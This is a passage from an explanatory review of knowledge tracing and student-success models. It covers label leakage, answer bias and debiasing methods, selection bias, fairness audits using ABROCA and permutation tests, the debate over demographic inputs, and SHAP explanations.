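| Model | ASSISTments 2009–10 (1.2 tags per question) | Same data with doubled tags (2.4) | Duolingo Spanish exercises (2.7) |
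|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.699 | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| DKT with mask label | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.868 |
| AKT | 0.733 | 0.636 | 0.702 |
| AKT with mask label | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.881 |

Doubling the tags lowered DKT's score by 0.07 and AKT's by 0.10, while the masked versions barely changed. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, since only the opportunity to copy changed. It also shows that leakage makes a model perform worse in use, even though it makes the model look better in a careless test.

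DKT's rise from 0.65 to 0.87 on Duolingo may not come entirely from stopping the leak, because the mask label also gives the model information about which tags make up a question. But Badran and Preisach tried another remedy, which uses the model's own prediction in place of the leaked answer. It also scored 0.868, so most of the improvement does seem to come from stopping the leak.

Leakage can change which model appears to be best. On an algebra dataset from 2005–06, DKT beat AKT by 0.807 to 0.759, but with the mask label, AKT led by 0.828 to 0.818. Developers face a similar risk when they choose between versions of one model. All-in-one evaluation is slow because it needs a separate pass for each tag, so they tend to use one-by-one evaluation during training and all-in-one evaluation only for the final test. They may then keep the version that is best at copying leaked answers. On the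 data with doubled tags, DKT's one-by-one scores during training were far higher than on the original data, although the answers were identical.

A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings* (Badran and Preisach, 2025), extended the experiment to SAKT and to DKT+, a variant of DKT designed to keep its mastery estimates from fluctuating. Both models had the same weakness. SAKT's score fell from 0.695 to 0.634 when the tags were doubled, but with the mask label it was about 0.72 on both versions of the data. Badran and Preisach also gave the models a new input, the number of steps since the student last met a skill, which improved predictions on several datasets.

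On Duolingo, DKT did slightly better (0.879) with each question's tags averaged into a single input than with the mask label. Averaging also gives each question one row. Xiong's method of treating each combination of tags as a separate skill works for ASSISTments, which has only 149 combinations, but Duolingo has 7,883, and a new question may have a combination that was absent from the training data.

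### Flipping future answers

A programming mistake can also give a model access to answers that come after the one it is predicting. Attention-based models such as SAKT and AKT are prone to this because they receive a student's whole history at once and rely on a mask in the code to hide the later answers.

Before auditing four knowledge tracing models, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) checked in *Accuracy Is Not Enough* whether the models used later answers to predict earlier ones. They recorded a model's prediction at one step in a student's sequence, flipped a later answer from right to wrong or the reverse, and ran the model again. Any change in the earlier prediction would mean that the model had used information from the future. The predictions of DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT stayed the same to the limit of the computer's precision. The audit then found that AKT's errors were more uneven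 between richer and poorer students than those of the other three models.

The test takes little effort, needs no new data and gives a yes-or-no answer, and a vendor could run it without showing anyone how the model works inside. But it would not catch leakage between skill tags. A question with several skills has a row for each one, all with the same result. The earlier rows count as the past when the model predicts the later ones, so a model that only copies the result would pass. To catch this leakage, a tester would have to flip the result in all of a question's rows together and check whether any prediction for that question changes. Dang and colleagues' data did not have this problem because each question had a single skill.

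### Guessing the commoner answer to each question

A model can score well without learning much about students, even when the dataset has no duplicates or leaks. Some questions are easy and others hard, so most have far more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?*, call this imbalance answer bias and measured how well a model can score by relying on it.

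One simple rule ignores the student completely and predicts, for each question, whichever result was more common in the training data. It was right 66.67% of the time on ASSISTments 2009–10, 66.68% on a later ASSISTments dataset from a 2017 competition, and 69.25% on a sample of about 4,700 students from EdNet, the records of a commercial AI tutor. Its AUC was between 0.68 and 0.70.

Next they changed the test. They resampled the test answers so that each question had as many right answers as wrong ones, repeating some answers and leaving out others. The models still trained on the ordinary data and still saw each student's full history, but the researchers only scored them on the resampled answers. On this test, the commoner-answer rule can do no better than 50%. The average accuracy of DKT, DKVMN and AKT fell by 11.19 points on the first dataset, 10.21 on the second and 17.25 on EdNet.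 Adding these falls to the models' scores on the rebalanced tests gives their average accuracy before rebalancing:

| Dataset | Commoner-answer rule, ordinary test | Three deep models, ordinary test | Three deep models, rebalanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 66.7% | 71.7% | 60.5% |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 66.7% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| EdNet | 69.3% | 69.4% | 52.2% |

On EdNet, three neural networks with access to each student's whole history were on average about as accurate as a rule that did not take into account which student was answering. On the two ASSISTments datasets, the networks were four or five points better.

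Cui and colleagues conclude that the models succeed largely by memorising the answer bias. That may be too strong, because BKT has no information about individual questions and so cannot memorise their usual answers, yet it scored lowest on the rebalanced tests, at 50% to 52%. It is hard to predict which students will differ from the majority on a given question, and a low score on the rebalanced tests does not show how a model reached its predictions on the ordinary ones.

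Cui and colleagues also do not explain how their rebalancing handles questions that every test student got right, which have no wrong answers to sample. There must be many such questions in ASSISTments 2009–10, which has only about 16 answers per question in total and therefore about three in the test set.

### Subtracting the question's effect

To remove the bias, Cui and colleagues first drew a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four elements: the student S, the question Q, the student's knowledge K of what the question asks, and the response R. Three routes lead to the response:

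- S and Q → K → R: the student knows, or does not know, what this question requires. This is the route that knowledge tracing is supposed to follow.
- S → R: some students guess well or make careless mistakes, whatever they know.
- Q → R: the question produces right or wrong answers regardless of who is answering. Cui and colleagues place the answer bias here.

Their method, CORE, gives each route its own part of the network. An existing model such as DKT handles the first route, and two small networks handle the others. Adding up the three outputs gives

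total = log σ(R_s + R_q + R_k)

where R_s, R_q and R_k are the outputs for the student, the question and the student's knowledge, and σ is the same function as in DKT. During training the model learns to predict answers in the ordinary way. Its question part also has to predict them alone, so that it absorbs as much of the answer bias as it can.

At test time, CORE asks what the model would predict if it knew the question but nothing about the student. It replaces R_s and R_k with a constant p, which it has learned during training, and subtracts the result:

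debiased score = log σ(R_s + R_q + R_k) − log σ(p + R_q + p)

A positive score means that this student is more likely to succeed than the question alone would suggest.

Suppose 90% of students get a question right. If the full model gives one student a 95% chance and another an 85% chance, their debiased scores are log 0.95 − log 0.90 = +0.05 and log 0.85 − log 0.90 = −0.06. An ordinary model predicts that both students will answer correctly, while CORE in effect predicts that only the first will.

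CORE raised DKT's accuracy on the three rebalanced tests from 58.4% to 64.2%, from 61.0% to 65.2% and from 51.4% to 55.7%. DKVMN and AKT gained a little over two points on average. On the first dataset, the improvement was largest for questions where more than 80% of the training answers had the same result, as expected if the method works as intended.

The subtraction produced only part of this gain. Cui and colleagues also tested DKT with the extra network parts but without the subtraction. On ASSISTments 2009–10 this version reached 62.2%, so almost two thirds of the gain came from the larger model. On the other two datasets, most of the gain came from the subtraction.

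### Is question difficulty a fair thing to use?

A serious objection to calling answer bias a bias is that difficulty is a legitimate guide to the next answer, and a model that ignored it would predict worse. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (2023), adding a term for each question's difficulty to a simple regression raised its AUC by 0.06 on ASSISTments data and by 0.09 on a dataset from Berkeley.

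Rebalancing throws this legitimate information away and would make even a perfect model look bad. On the question that 90% of students get right, half the class might have a 95% chance of answering correctly and the other half an 85% chance. A model that estimates both chances exactly will predict a correct answer from every student and be 90% accurate. After rebalancing, half of the answers used to test the model are incorrect, so the same predictions are only 50% accurate.

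AUC is a little fairer. For this one question, it is 0.64 both before and after rebalancing, because it depends on how right answers rank against wrong ones, not on how many there are of each. But Cui and colleagues calculated AUC across all the questions together, as is usual. A good model predicts a higher chance of a right answer on easy questions than on hard ones. After rebalancing, those differences no longer predict anything and only disturb the ranking. So part of the 9 to 16 point fall in AUC also comes from how the models were tested.

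The same example shows why CORE does well on rebalanced data. If it predicts that the stronger half of the class will answer correctly and the weaker half incorrectly, its accuracy on the rebalanced answers is 64% instead of 50%, even though it has learned nothing new about the students. On the ordinary answers, its accuracy would drop from 90% to 55%, because most of the weaker half get the question right. Cui and colleagues compare CORE with other models only on the rebalanced tests, so their results do not show how much accuracy it loses on ordinary answers.

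The correlation between a question and its usual result is therefore real. The experiments' more important finding for teachers is that a knowledge tracing model's reported accuracy is a poor measure of how well it can tell one student from another, since a rule with no information about students achieves most of that accuracy. A score like CORE's, which compares a student with what is normal for the question, is closer to what a mastery bar is supposed to show.

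Cui and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who has repeatedly failed on a concept and then gets an easy question about it. DKT predicts a right answer because most students get the question right. DKT with CORE predicts a wrong answer, which is what the student gave. This is one of three examples they selected, but a teacher would want to know about a student like this.

### Questions that students never answered

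Later researchers have applied similar corrections to other imbalances. *Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced DisKT, a model that subtracts an effect that comes from students' uneven performance across concepts. All of this work takes the recorded answers as given and corrects what a model learns from them. *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses selection bias, which arises because some answers are never recorded.

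Students skip questions that look too hard or too dull, and an adaptive tutor chooses questions to match its estimate of the student's level. As a result, the data contain few answers from weak students to hard questions. A model trained on these data can be wrong about those cases without any penalty, and if the tutor uses the model's predictions to choose the next questions, the gap in the data can widen.

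Suppose 100 students are comfortable with fractions and 100 are not. The model's average error would be 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, so its true average error is 0.5. But 90 of the comfortable students attempt a fractions question, and only 30 of the others do. The average error over the 120 recorded answers is 0.35, and ordinary training is designed to reduce this lower figure.

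One way to correct this is to give more weight to answers from students who seldom attempt such questions. Another is to estimate what the error would have been on the missing answers. Zhan and colleagues combine the two in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate. For each student, step and skill, they compute

estimated error = ê + (o / p̂)(e − ê)

Here ê is a second network's estimate of the model's error, and e is the actual error, which is available only if the student answered. The indicator o is 1 if the student answered and 0 if not, and p̂ is the estimated probability that the student would answer.

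In the fractions example, suppose the second network predicts an error of 0.4 for everyone, which is wrong for both groups. The formula still gives an average of 0.5 if the estimated chances of answering (0.9 and 0.3) are correct. It also gives 0.5 if the predicted errors are correct and the chances are wrong. If both are wrong, with a predicted error of 0.4 and a chance of 0.6 for everyone, the result is 0.35, the same as without the correction.

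Dividing by a small probability can make the estimate unstable, because a single answer from a student who rarely attempts such questions then gets a large weight. Zhan and colleagues therefore penalize abrupt changes between steps in the second network's representation of a student, on the grounds that people acquire skills gradually.

Zhan and colleagues added the method to six models, including DKT, AKT and DisKT, and tested each on nine datasets. AUC rose in 52 of the 54 comparisons, but the change was 0.02 or less in all but eight. The largest gain was for AKT on one dataset, from 0.735 to 0.772. On EdNet the gains were below 0.01, and DisKT got slightly worse. They point out that students on EdNet must complete questions in fixed bundles, so they have less room to skip and there should be less bias to correct.

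That pattern supports their explanation, but the tests have a weakness that is hard to avoid. The held-out answers come from the same students' logs and are as selective as the training data, so a higher AUC does not show that the model is now right about the questions students skipped. The method also cannot distinguish a question that a student avoided from one that the tutor never offered, because it treats every skill without an answer at a given step the same way.

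Zhan and colleagues also created artificial datasets in which they controlled the strength of the selection bias. The models got worse as the bias increased, and the correction helped at every level. It helped even when there was no selection bias, which they attributed to a general steadying effect on training. Some of the improvement on real data may have the same cause. A more direct test would give students randomly selected questions, including ones they would normally skip, and check the model's predictions against their answers.

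## Comparing prediction errors between groups of students

A model trained on clean data can still work well for most students and badly for some. The usual way to check is to measure its errors separately for each group, such as girls and boys or richer and poorer students. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) call this slicing analysis in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*. It requires only the model's predictions, the actual outcomes and each student's group, so it can be done without access to the inside of the model.

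### Error rates, AUC and ABROCA

Suppose a college has 800 full-time and 200 part-time students, and a quarter of each group drop out. Its model flags 160 of the 200 full-time dropouts but only 20 of the 50 part-time ones. Overall it catches 180 of 250 dropouts, or 72%, but that figure does not show that it misses most of the part-time dropouts. The share of dropouts a model misses is its false negative rate, which here is 20% for full-time students and 60% for part-time students. The false positive rate is the share of students who stayed that the model wrongly flagged.

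A model meets a standard called equalized odds if both rates are the same in groups A and B:

P(flagged | A, stayed) = P(flagged | B, stayed)

P(flagged | A, dropped out) = P(flagged | B, dropped out)

A cruder standard, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of students in each group. Gardner and his co-authors object that if one group does drop out more often, a model that meets this standard cannot reflect the difference, so it is less useful for directing help.

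Error rates depend on the cut-off, and a college may change its cut-off when it hires another adviser. AUC covers all cut-offs at once, so many audits compare it across groups. But groups with the same AUC can still get very different service. Suppose that in group A the model ranks half of the dropouts above everyone else and orders the remaining students at random. In group B it ranks half of the students who stayed below everyone else and orders the rest at random. The AUC is 0.75 in both groups. An adviser with time for only a few calls will reach dropouts in group A, but many of the calls in group B will go to students who would have stayed.

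ABROCA, which Gardner and colleagues introduced, picks up such differences. It measures the area between the two groups' ROC curves:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt

Here t is the false positive rate, and ROC_A(t) is the share of group A's dropouts that the model correctly flags at that rate. The absolute value prevents ranges of t where the model does better for A from cancelling ranges where it does better for B. In the example, ABROCA is 0.17 even though the AUCs are equal. If one curve lies above the other everywhere, ABROCA equals the difference between the two AUCs.

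A model can have a low ABROCA and still predict badly. Gardner and colleagues point out that a developer could reduce ABROCA to zero by adding random noise to one group's predictions until they are as bad as the other group's.

### Why small samples inflate ABROCA

Two ROC curves drawn from limited data never coincide exactly, and because ABROCA uses the absolute value of the gap between them, every chance difference adds to the total. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, measured this effect by simulating a model that was equally good for two groups of equal size, with a true AUC of 0.8 in each, so the correct ABROCA was zero. The median simulated ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 students in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 students, 95% of the simulated values lay in a range that started at 0.03, so even a sample at the low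 end of that range would have suggested some bias. The inflation was worse when one group or one outcome made up 90% of the data, as is common with ethnic minorities and with dropout.

No standard statistical distribution describes these chance values well. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, therefore proposes a permutation test, which builds the comparison from the data themselves:

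1. Compute ABROCA for the two real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels at random among the students, leaving predictions and outcomes alone, and compute ABROCA again.
3. Repeat this many times, to find out which values occur when group membership has nothing to do with the model's errors.
4. Take the share of shuffled values that exceed the real one. This is the p-value, and a value below 0.05 counts as significant by convention.

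The test shows whether chance alone could have produced an inflated ABROCA, but it does not reduce the inflation. With 100 students and an ABROCA of 0.08, about half of the shuffles would give a larger value.

Comparing AUC between groups can miss real differences, even with large samples. In Borchers's simulations, a test set of 1,000 students was enough to detect an AUC difference of 0.1 80% of the time. For differences of 0.05 or less, the detection rate was well below 80% even with 2,000 students, and imbalanced groups or outcomes lowered it further. A school that audits a few hundred students and finds no significant gap therefore has very little evidence that no gap exists.

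### The audit of four deep knowledge tracing models

For their audit, Dang and colleagues trained DKT, DKVMN, SAKT and AKT on 15.9 million multiple-choice mathematics answers by 118,971 students on Eedi, an online learning platform. They also used 166,875 assessments by 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The Open University scores work from 0 to 100, and they counted a score of 70 or more as a correct answer.

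They ran a permutation test on every ABROCA, shuffling labels between students rather than between individual answers because one student's answers resemble each other. The main audit involved 44 of these tests, and about two would look significant at the 0.05 level by chance alone, so they also corrected for multiple tests.

On Eedi, the main finding was that all four models predicted answers less well for students eligible for free school meals or a related payment, a common British indicator of poverty. The gap between these students and others was significant for every model, with an ABROCA between 0.018 and 0.023.

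| Model | AUC, Eedi | ABROCA by free school meals, Eedi | ABROCA by gender, Eedi | ABROCA by gender, Open University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| AKT without item difficulty | 0.766 | 0.018 | 0.003 | not reported |

Gender made almost no difference to prediction errors on Eedi. At the Open University, the models predicted women's results less well than men's, and for three of the four models the gap remained after the correction. The models' errors did not differ significantly between students from poorer and average areas. A vendor's audit on one platform is therefore weak evidence about errors on another, even if the model is the same.

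The gaps are small. On Eedi, the AUC was about two points lower for students on free school meals than for the others, and Dang and colleagues do not claim that this harmed anyone. They could detect this gap because their test set included 1,702 students on free school meals, with an average of 148 predictions each. In a single school, it would almost certainly go unnoticed. Even on Eedi, the audit is partial because 71% of students had no eligibility record.

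### The most accurate model had the largest gap

AKT was the most accurate model on Eedi by four points of AUC, but it also had the largest gap between richer and poorer students. To check whether the larger gap was due to chance, Dang and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the test students and compared AKT with DKT on the same samples. AKT's ABROCA was higher by 0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0025 to 0.0068. Retraining both models from different random starting points changed almost nothing.

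AKT learns a difficulty value for each question, while the other three models use only the skill a question tests. When Dang and colleagues removed this component and left the rest of the model unchanged, AUC fell to 0.766 and ABROCA to 0.018, about the same as for the other models. The component was therefore the source of both the accuracy gain and the additional gap. It also affected a gap by age, since AKT's AUC was 1.7 points higher for under-13s than for students of 16 and over with the component, and slightly lower without it. One possible explanation, which Dang and colleagues did not test, is that students from different backgrounds get different questions, so the difficulty values partly reflect who usually answers them.

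AKT's overall AUC was four points higher than DKT's, and the gap between richer and poorer students was half a point wider. AKT therefore probably predicted poorer students' answers better than DKT did, although the improvement was smaller for them than for richer students. This makes it misleading to conclude, as Dang and colleagues do, that AKT's accuracy comes partly from disadvantaging poorer students. The paper lists going back to DKT as an option after a failed audit, but this would narrow the gap mostly by making predictions worse for richer students. More accurate models are also not always less fair. Gardner and colleagues compared five dropout models on 44 online courses with over four million learners and found no strict trade-off between AUC and the gap by gender.

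The gap also varies widely between skills. Dang and colleagues computed AKT's ABROCA for each of 195 mathematics skills, again comparing students on free school meals with the rest. The highest value was 0.122, more than five times the overall figure. The smaller samples for each skill inflate these values somewhat, and the highest of 195 values is always partly due to chance. The median across skills was 0.029 for the real groups and 0.018 with shuffled labels, so chance explains much of the typical skill's gap but not all of it. The gap remained significant after correction in 39 skills. Dang and colleagues treat 39 as an upper limit because they shuffled single answers rather than whole students for this analysis, which makes significance too easy to reach.

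### Changing the pass mark changed the conclusion

The choice of 70 as the threshold for a correct answer was a practical one. The Open University's official pass mark is 40, but about 96% of assessments reach it, which leaves few failures to rank. Dang and colleagues repeated the audit with thresholds of 40 and 60:

| Score that counts as correct | Gap by gender | Gap by area deprivation |
|---|---|---|
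| 40 | 0.032–0.039, significant | 0.032–0.039, significant |
| 60 | 0.007–0.014, not significant | not reported |
| 70 | 0.015–0.019, significant | 0.004–0.005, not significant |

"Significant" here means before any correction for multiple tests, and at a threshold of 40 some of the p-values were only just below 0.05. The larger values at 40 are also expected when the outcome is split 96 to 4. Still, an auditor who tried only one threshold could have reported a gap by gender, a gap by both gender and deprivation, or no gap by gender, all from the same students and assessments. Schools make a similar choice when they decide what counts as failing, but they seldom think of it as part of a fairness check.

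### Reweighting and adversarial training

Dang and colleagues then tried two standard methods of reducing a gap. The first, reweighting, makes some training examples count for more than others. An answer from group g with result y gets the weight

w(g, y) ∝ P(g)P(y) / P(g, y)

so that, after weighting, right and wrong answers are equally common in every group. In the Eedi test data, 52.9% of answers from students on free school meals were right, compared with 60.0% for the others. With those proportions, a right answer from a student on free school meals would count 1.11 times and a wrong one 0.88 times. For the other students, both weights would be within 4% of 1. Such mild adjustments were never likely to change a large network much, and they did not.

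Adversarial training adds a second, small network that predicts a student's group from the main model's hidden state. The main model is then trained to make these predictions fail, and a number λ sets how strongly. If the main model had been using hidden signs of poverty or gender, this should remove them.

Neither method had a useful effect. ABROCA changed by 0.0015 or less in every case except AKT on the Open University data with λ at 1. There, the gap by gender fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but AUC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711. At weaker settings the gap did not change.

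The method worked as designed, since at full strength the second network could guess the group no better than chance, but the gap remained. This counts against the idea that the models identify poor students and treat them differently. Dang and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the data, for example in noisier records for some groups. The evidence is weakest for AKT, the model with the largest gap on Eedi, because its second network never learned to guess the group even at the weakest setting and may have been a poor detector.

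ABROCA depends only on how a model ranks students within each group. Raising every score in one group by the same amount can change who falls below a cut-off, but it doesn't change that group's ROC curve. A method that mainly moves a group's scores up or down can therefore reduce a gap in error rates without affecting ABROCA.

This may be why Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with data from the same university. They predicted whether 25,690 students would pass or fail a course, using logistic regression and gradient boosting models with nine inputs, including clicks, average scores and demographic data. They compared groups by gender, age, disability and area deprivation. The standard models were often biased, but methods such as reweighting or leaving out the demographic input reduced the disparities with an acceptable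 loss of accuracy. They measured fairness by differences in error rates at a fixed cut-off, which are easier to change than ABROCA. Their task also differed, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Earlier audits of Bayesian knowledge tracing

Before this audit, most evidence on fairness in knowledge tracing came from BKT, and it was reassuring. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, studied 5,856 students who used MATHia in 12 schools in one north-eastern US district. They fitted BKT to all the students, then compared its predictions with actual answers for groups defined by race, gender, special needs, English learner status and poverty, and for combinations such as Hispanic girls. The model performed almost equally well for every group.

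Two features of the setting may have helped. Carnegie Learning has used BKT in this software for over two decades and has changed questions that the model predicted badly. In addition, 72% of the students were economically disadvantaged, so the parameters mostly describe them, whereas on Eedi only a quarter of the test students with a known status were eligible for free school meals. Zambrano and his co-authors also left out combinations with fewer than ten students, too few for any method to give reliable results.

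Average accuracy can also hide bias in BKT. *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability* (Stinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared weaker and stronger readers among 8,549 users of a mathematics program. BKT was equally accurate for both groups on average, but it was biased for particular skills. Mastery rates based on first answers were 69% for weaker readers and 78% for stronger readers. BKT does not model reading ability separately, so it treats a student who can add fractions but struggles to read a word problem like one who cannot add fractions.

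None of these studies ran both BKT and deep models on the same students, and a gap of 0.018 would count as "almost equal" in many audits, so the results don't establish that BKT is fairer.

### Predicting who will graduate

Larger gaps appear in models that predict long-term outcomes. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, whose final version came out in 2024, used a national survey that followed American students from tenth grade in 2002. They predicted who, among those who went to a four-year college, would have a bachelor's degree eight years after finishing high school. The 27 inputs covered students' background, grades, preparation for college and type of school. Four common kinds of model were all about 77% accurate. The figures below are for the random forest:

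| Group | Earned a degree | Predicted to earn one | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Non-graduates wrongly predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 89% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 84% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 61% | 21% | 28% |
| Black | 56% | 60% | 19% | 33% |

Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students, which is true for students who graduated but not for overall accuracy. The model wrongly predicted that about a fifth of Black and Hispanic graduates would not graduate. Its predictions were correct for 81% of Black students who graduated and 67% of those who did not, or roughly 75% of Black students overall. The same calculation gives 76% for Hispanic, 76% for Asian and 73% for White students. The model made about as many mistakes in each group, but it often predicted that White and Asian students would graduate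 when they did not, and it more often missed Black and Hispanic students who did graduate.

Which students are harmed depends on how a college uses the score. If it influences admissions or scholarships, Black and Hispanic students lose opportunities they would have used well. If it decides who gets extra help, the model overlooks about two thirds of the White students who will not finish, but only a third of the Black students who will not. In *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color* (Sparks, 2024), Anahideh mentions both uses.

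Gándara and colleagues also tested four methods of reducing the gaps. Reweighting did very little, which suggests that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the training data was not the main problem. Altering the other inputs until they no longer differed between groups helped more, especially for Black students. The best results came from building a fairness requirement into the training. A second method of that kind raised accuracy by at least ten points, which is surprising for a technique that adds a constraint. None of the four removed the gaps. Results also varied more between random splits of the data for the smaller groups, so a college that tried only one split could easily have got a flattering or an alarming result.

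Some audits find no clear difference between groups. At a large university in the Philippines, researchers used 48.7 million records of online activity during the pandemic to predict whether students' grades would be below average. Internet access differs widely across the country, so they checked whether the predictions were worse for students in some regions. The AUC of their best model was between 0.74 and 0.77 in every region. However, 4,816 of the students lived in or around Manila and only 138 and 131 lived in two of the other regions, so the audit could have missed moderate differences there.

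### Should a model use race or income as an input?

Auditors need each student's group to compare errors between groups, but a model can make predictions without it. Whether to include this information in the model is disputed. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, by Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, sets out the arguments on both sides and argues against including it. Among commercial products, PowerSchool has used demographic data to predict risk in American schools, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus have left it out.

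The first argument for giving a model demographic data is that it can make predictions more accurate. If racism or poverty makes a student more likely to drop out in ways that grades and attendance do not capture, a model without demographic data will underestimate that student's risk. Baker and colleagues cite one study in which adding race as an input substantially improved models of college grades, but also others in which it did not help or even made the models worse.

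Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues, in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, offer a likely explanation for the disagreement. They trained models on four public datasets with and without demographic inputs. When the data included earlier grades or records of activity, adding demographics made no meaningful difference to performance. On data from the Open University, a model using only demographics did no better than predicting that everyone would pass. For Colombian engineering students, demographics alone helped, but adding them to a model that already had earlier test scores lowered its typical error only from 14.4 to 14.3 points. Poverty may well affect results, but a student's record of grades and attendance already reflects most of that effect.

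The models used the demographic inputs anyway. In a gradient boosting model for Portuguese secondary students, these inputs accounted for 26% of total feature importance, although the model was no more accurate with them. When Cohausz and colleagues deleted the demographic terms from a trained linear model, its prediction changed for 33% of the Open University students. They did not retrain the model, so the predictions of one trained without these inputs might differ for fewer students. Even so, the demographic inputs look like the same kind of shortcut as hours logged in was in the earlier quiz example.

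The second argument is moral. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), whom Baker and colleagues quote, found that including such attributes had little effect on accuracy, but still favoured including them. They argue that deliberately leaving race out can amount to "color-blind" racism, which maintains inequality by ignoring it. When a model uses only absences and suspensions, a student's risk looks like the student's own doing, even if the school suspends Black students for things it forgives in others.

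Baker and colleagues accept part of this but reply that including race can do the same damage in a different way. An adviser who learns that a student is at risk partly because she is Black may conclude that the cause lies in her culture or family, and that the school can do nothing about it. Baker and colleagues also describe a model of course grades that became more accurate when researchers added race. Among students with the same assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group had received lower final grades. The model had probably learned the instructors' bias. Warning those instructors that such students are "at risk" would hardly solve the problem, and might confirm what they already believed.

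They also point out that an adviser can do something about absences or late assignments, but not about a student's race. If race and absences are correlated, a model that includes both may give race some of the weight that would otherwise go to absences, which makes the explanation the adviser sees less useful. Students from favoured groups can lose out too. A wealthy White student who is failing his courses may get a reassuring score because students like him usually graduate.

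They conclude that schools should collect demographic data to check a model for fairness, but not to make the predictions. The evidence supports this for scores that advisers see during the term, because the argument that demographic data improve accuracy is weak once the model has grades and activity data. The case is less clear before a student's first term, when there may be little else to use. It also depends on what the predictions are for. Gándara and colleagues note that a model that predicts worse outcomes for a disadvantaged group could justify giving that group more financial aid.

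### Why removing the variable is not enough

Suppose a student's result depends on family income with a weight of 1, and a score based on postal codes correlates with income at 0.8 but has no effect of its own, with all three standardized. An ordinary regression given both inputs and enough data assigns a weight of 1 to income and 0 to the postal code score. If the developer removes income, the postal code score gets a weight of 0.8. The model now looks neutral but still makes much the same distinctions, less precisely. Cohausz and colleagues give the example of a school's name, which can reveal a student's gender if the school is for girls.

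A developer cannot simply remove every variable correlated with race or income, because those variables include most of what predicts success. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish proxies from mediating variables. A proxy predicts the outcome only because it indicates which group a student belongs to. Their example is the cheese that the American government once gave to poor families, since receiving it shows only that a family is poor. A mediating variable is part of how the disadvantage affects the outcome. For example, poverty may cause absences, and absences make any student, rich or poor, more likely to drop out. Absences are therefore a reasonable input, and one that a school can act on.

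Many real inputs mix useful information about students with bias. A suspension usually reflects both something the student did and whom the school chooses to punish. Admission test scores predict college results but are also closely linked to race. According to Sparks's account of the Gándara study, low scores were a less accurate guide for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. No calculation on the model's output can separate the useful information from the bias, so someone has to know, for example, how the school hands out suspensions.

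### What a gap between groups cannot show

A gap between groups can have many causes besides a shortcut. In the Eedi test data, students on free school meals had answered 148 questions on average, compared with 180 for the others, so the models had less data on each of them. AUC can also be lower for a group because its members have similar chances of success, as in the earlier comparison of two courses. Dang and colleagues came closest to finding a cause when they removed AKT's difficulty values, which required rebuilding the model. They could not have identified that component from the ABROCA figures alone.

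The opposite error, taking equal accuracy across groups as a sign that a model is sound, is easier to make. Suppose women and men in the invented course from earlier were equally likely to use phones and to be in the stricter marker's section. The rule "laptop passes, phone fails" would then have the same AUC for both, 0.75 in the first year and 0.50 in the next, and its ABROCA would be zero apart from chance variation. The rule would have passed an audit by gender in both years.

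## Examining how a model reaches its predictions

A neural network does not state its rules in sentences, so people cannot spot a bad rule, such as "students on laptops pass and students on phones fail", by reading it. Researchers instead estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, compare the network's internal values between groups of students, or follow its predictions from one answer to the next. Some build the network around written rules so that people can read at least part of it.

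### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods of post-hoc explanation. Take an invented model that predicts a student's risk of failing from missed assignments and from logins this week:

| | Three or more logins | Fewer than three logins |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three missed assignments | 10% | 20% |
| More than three missed assignments | 40% | 90% |

Half of the students have missed more than three assignments, half have logged in fewer than three times, and the two are unrelated, so the average risk is 40%. One student has missed ten assignments and logged in twice. The model gives this student a risk of 90%, which is 50 percentage points above the average.

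SHAP divides those 50 points between the inputs. It starts from the average and fills in the student's values one at a time, in every possible order:

- Assignments first: with ten missed assignments and logins unknown, the average risk is 65%, so assignments add 25 points. Logins then add the other 25.
- Logins first: with two logins and assignments unknown, the average risk is 55%, so logins add 15 points. Assignments then add 35.

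Averaging over the two orders gives assignments 30 points and logins 20. In general,

contribution of input i = average over all orders of [v(earlier inputs and i) − v(earlier inputs)]

where v is the average prediction when the listed inputs have this student's values and the others vary. With dozens of inputs there are far too many orders to try, so the software estimates the result.

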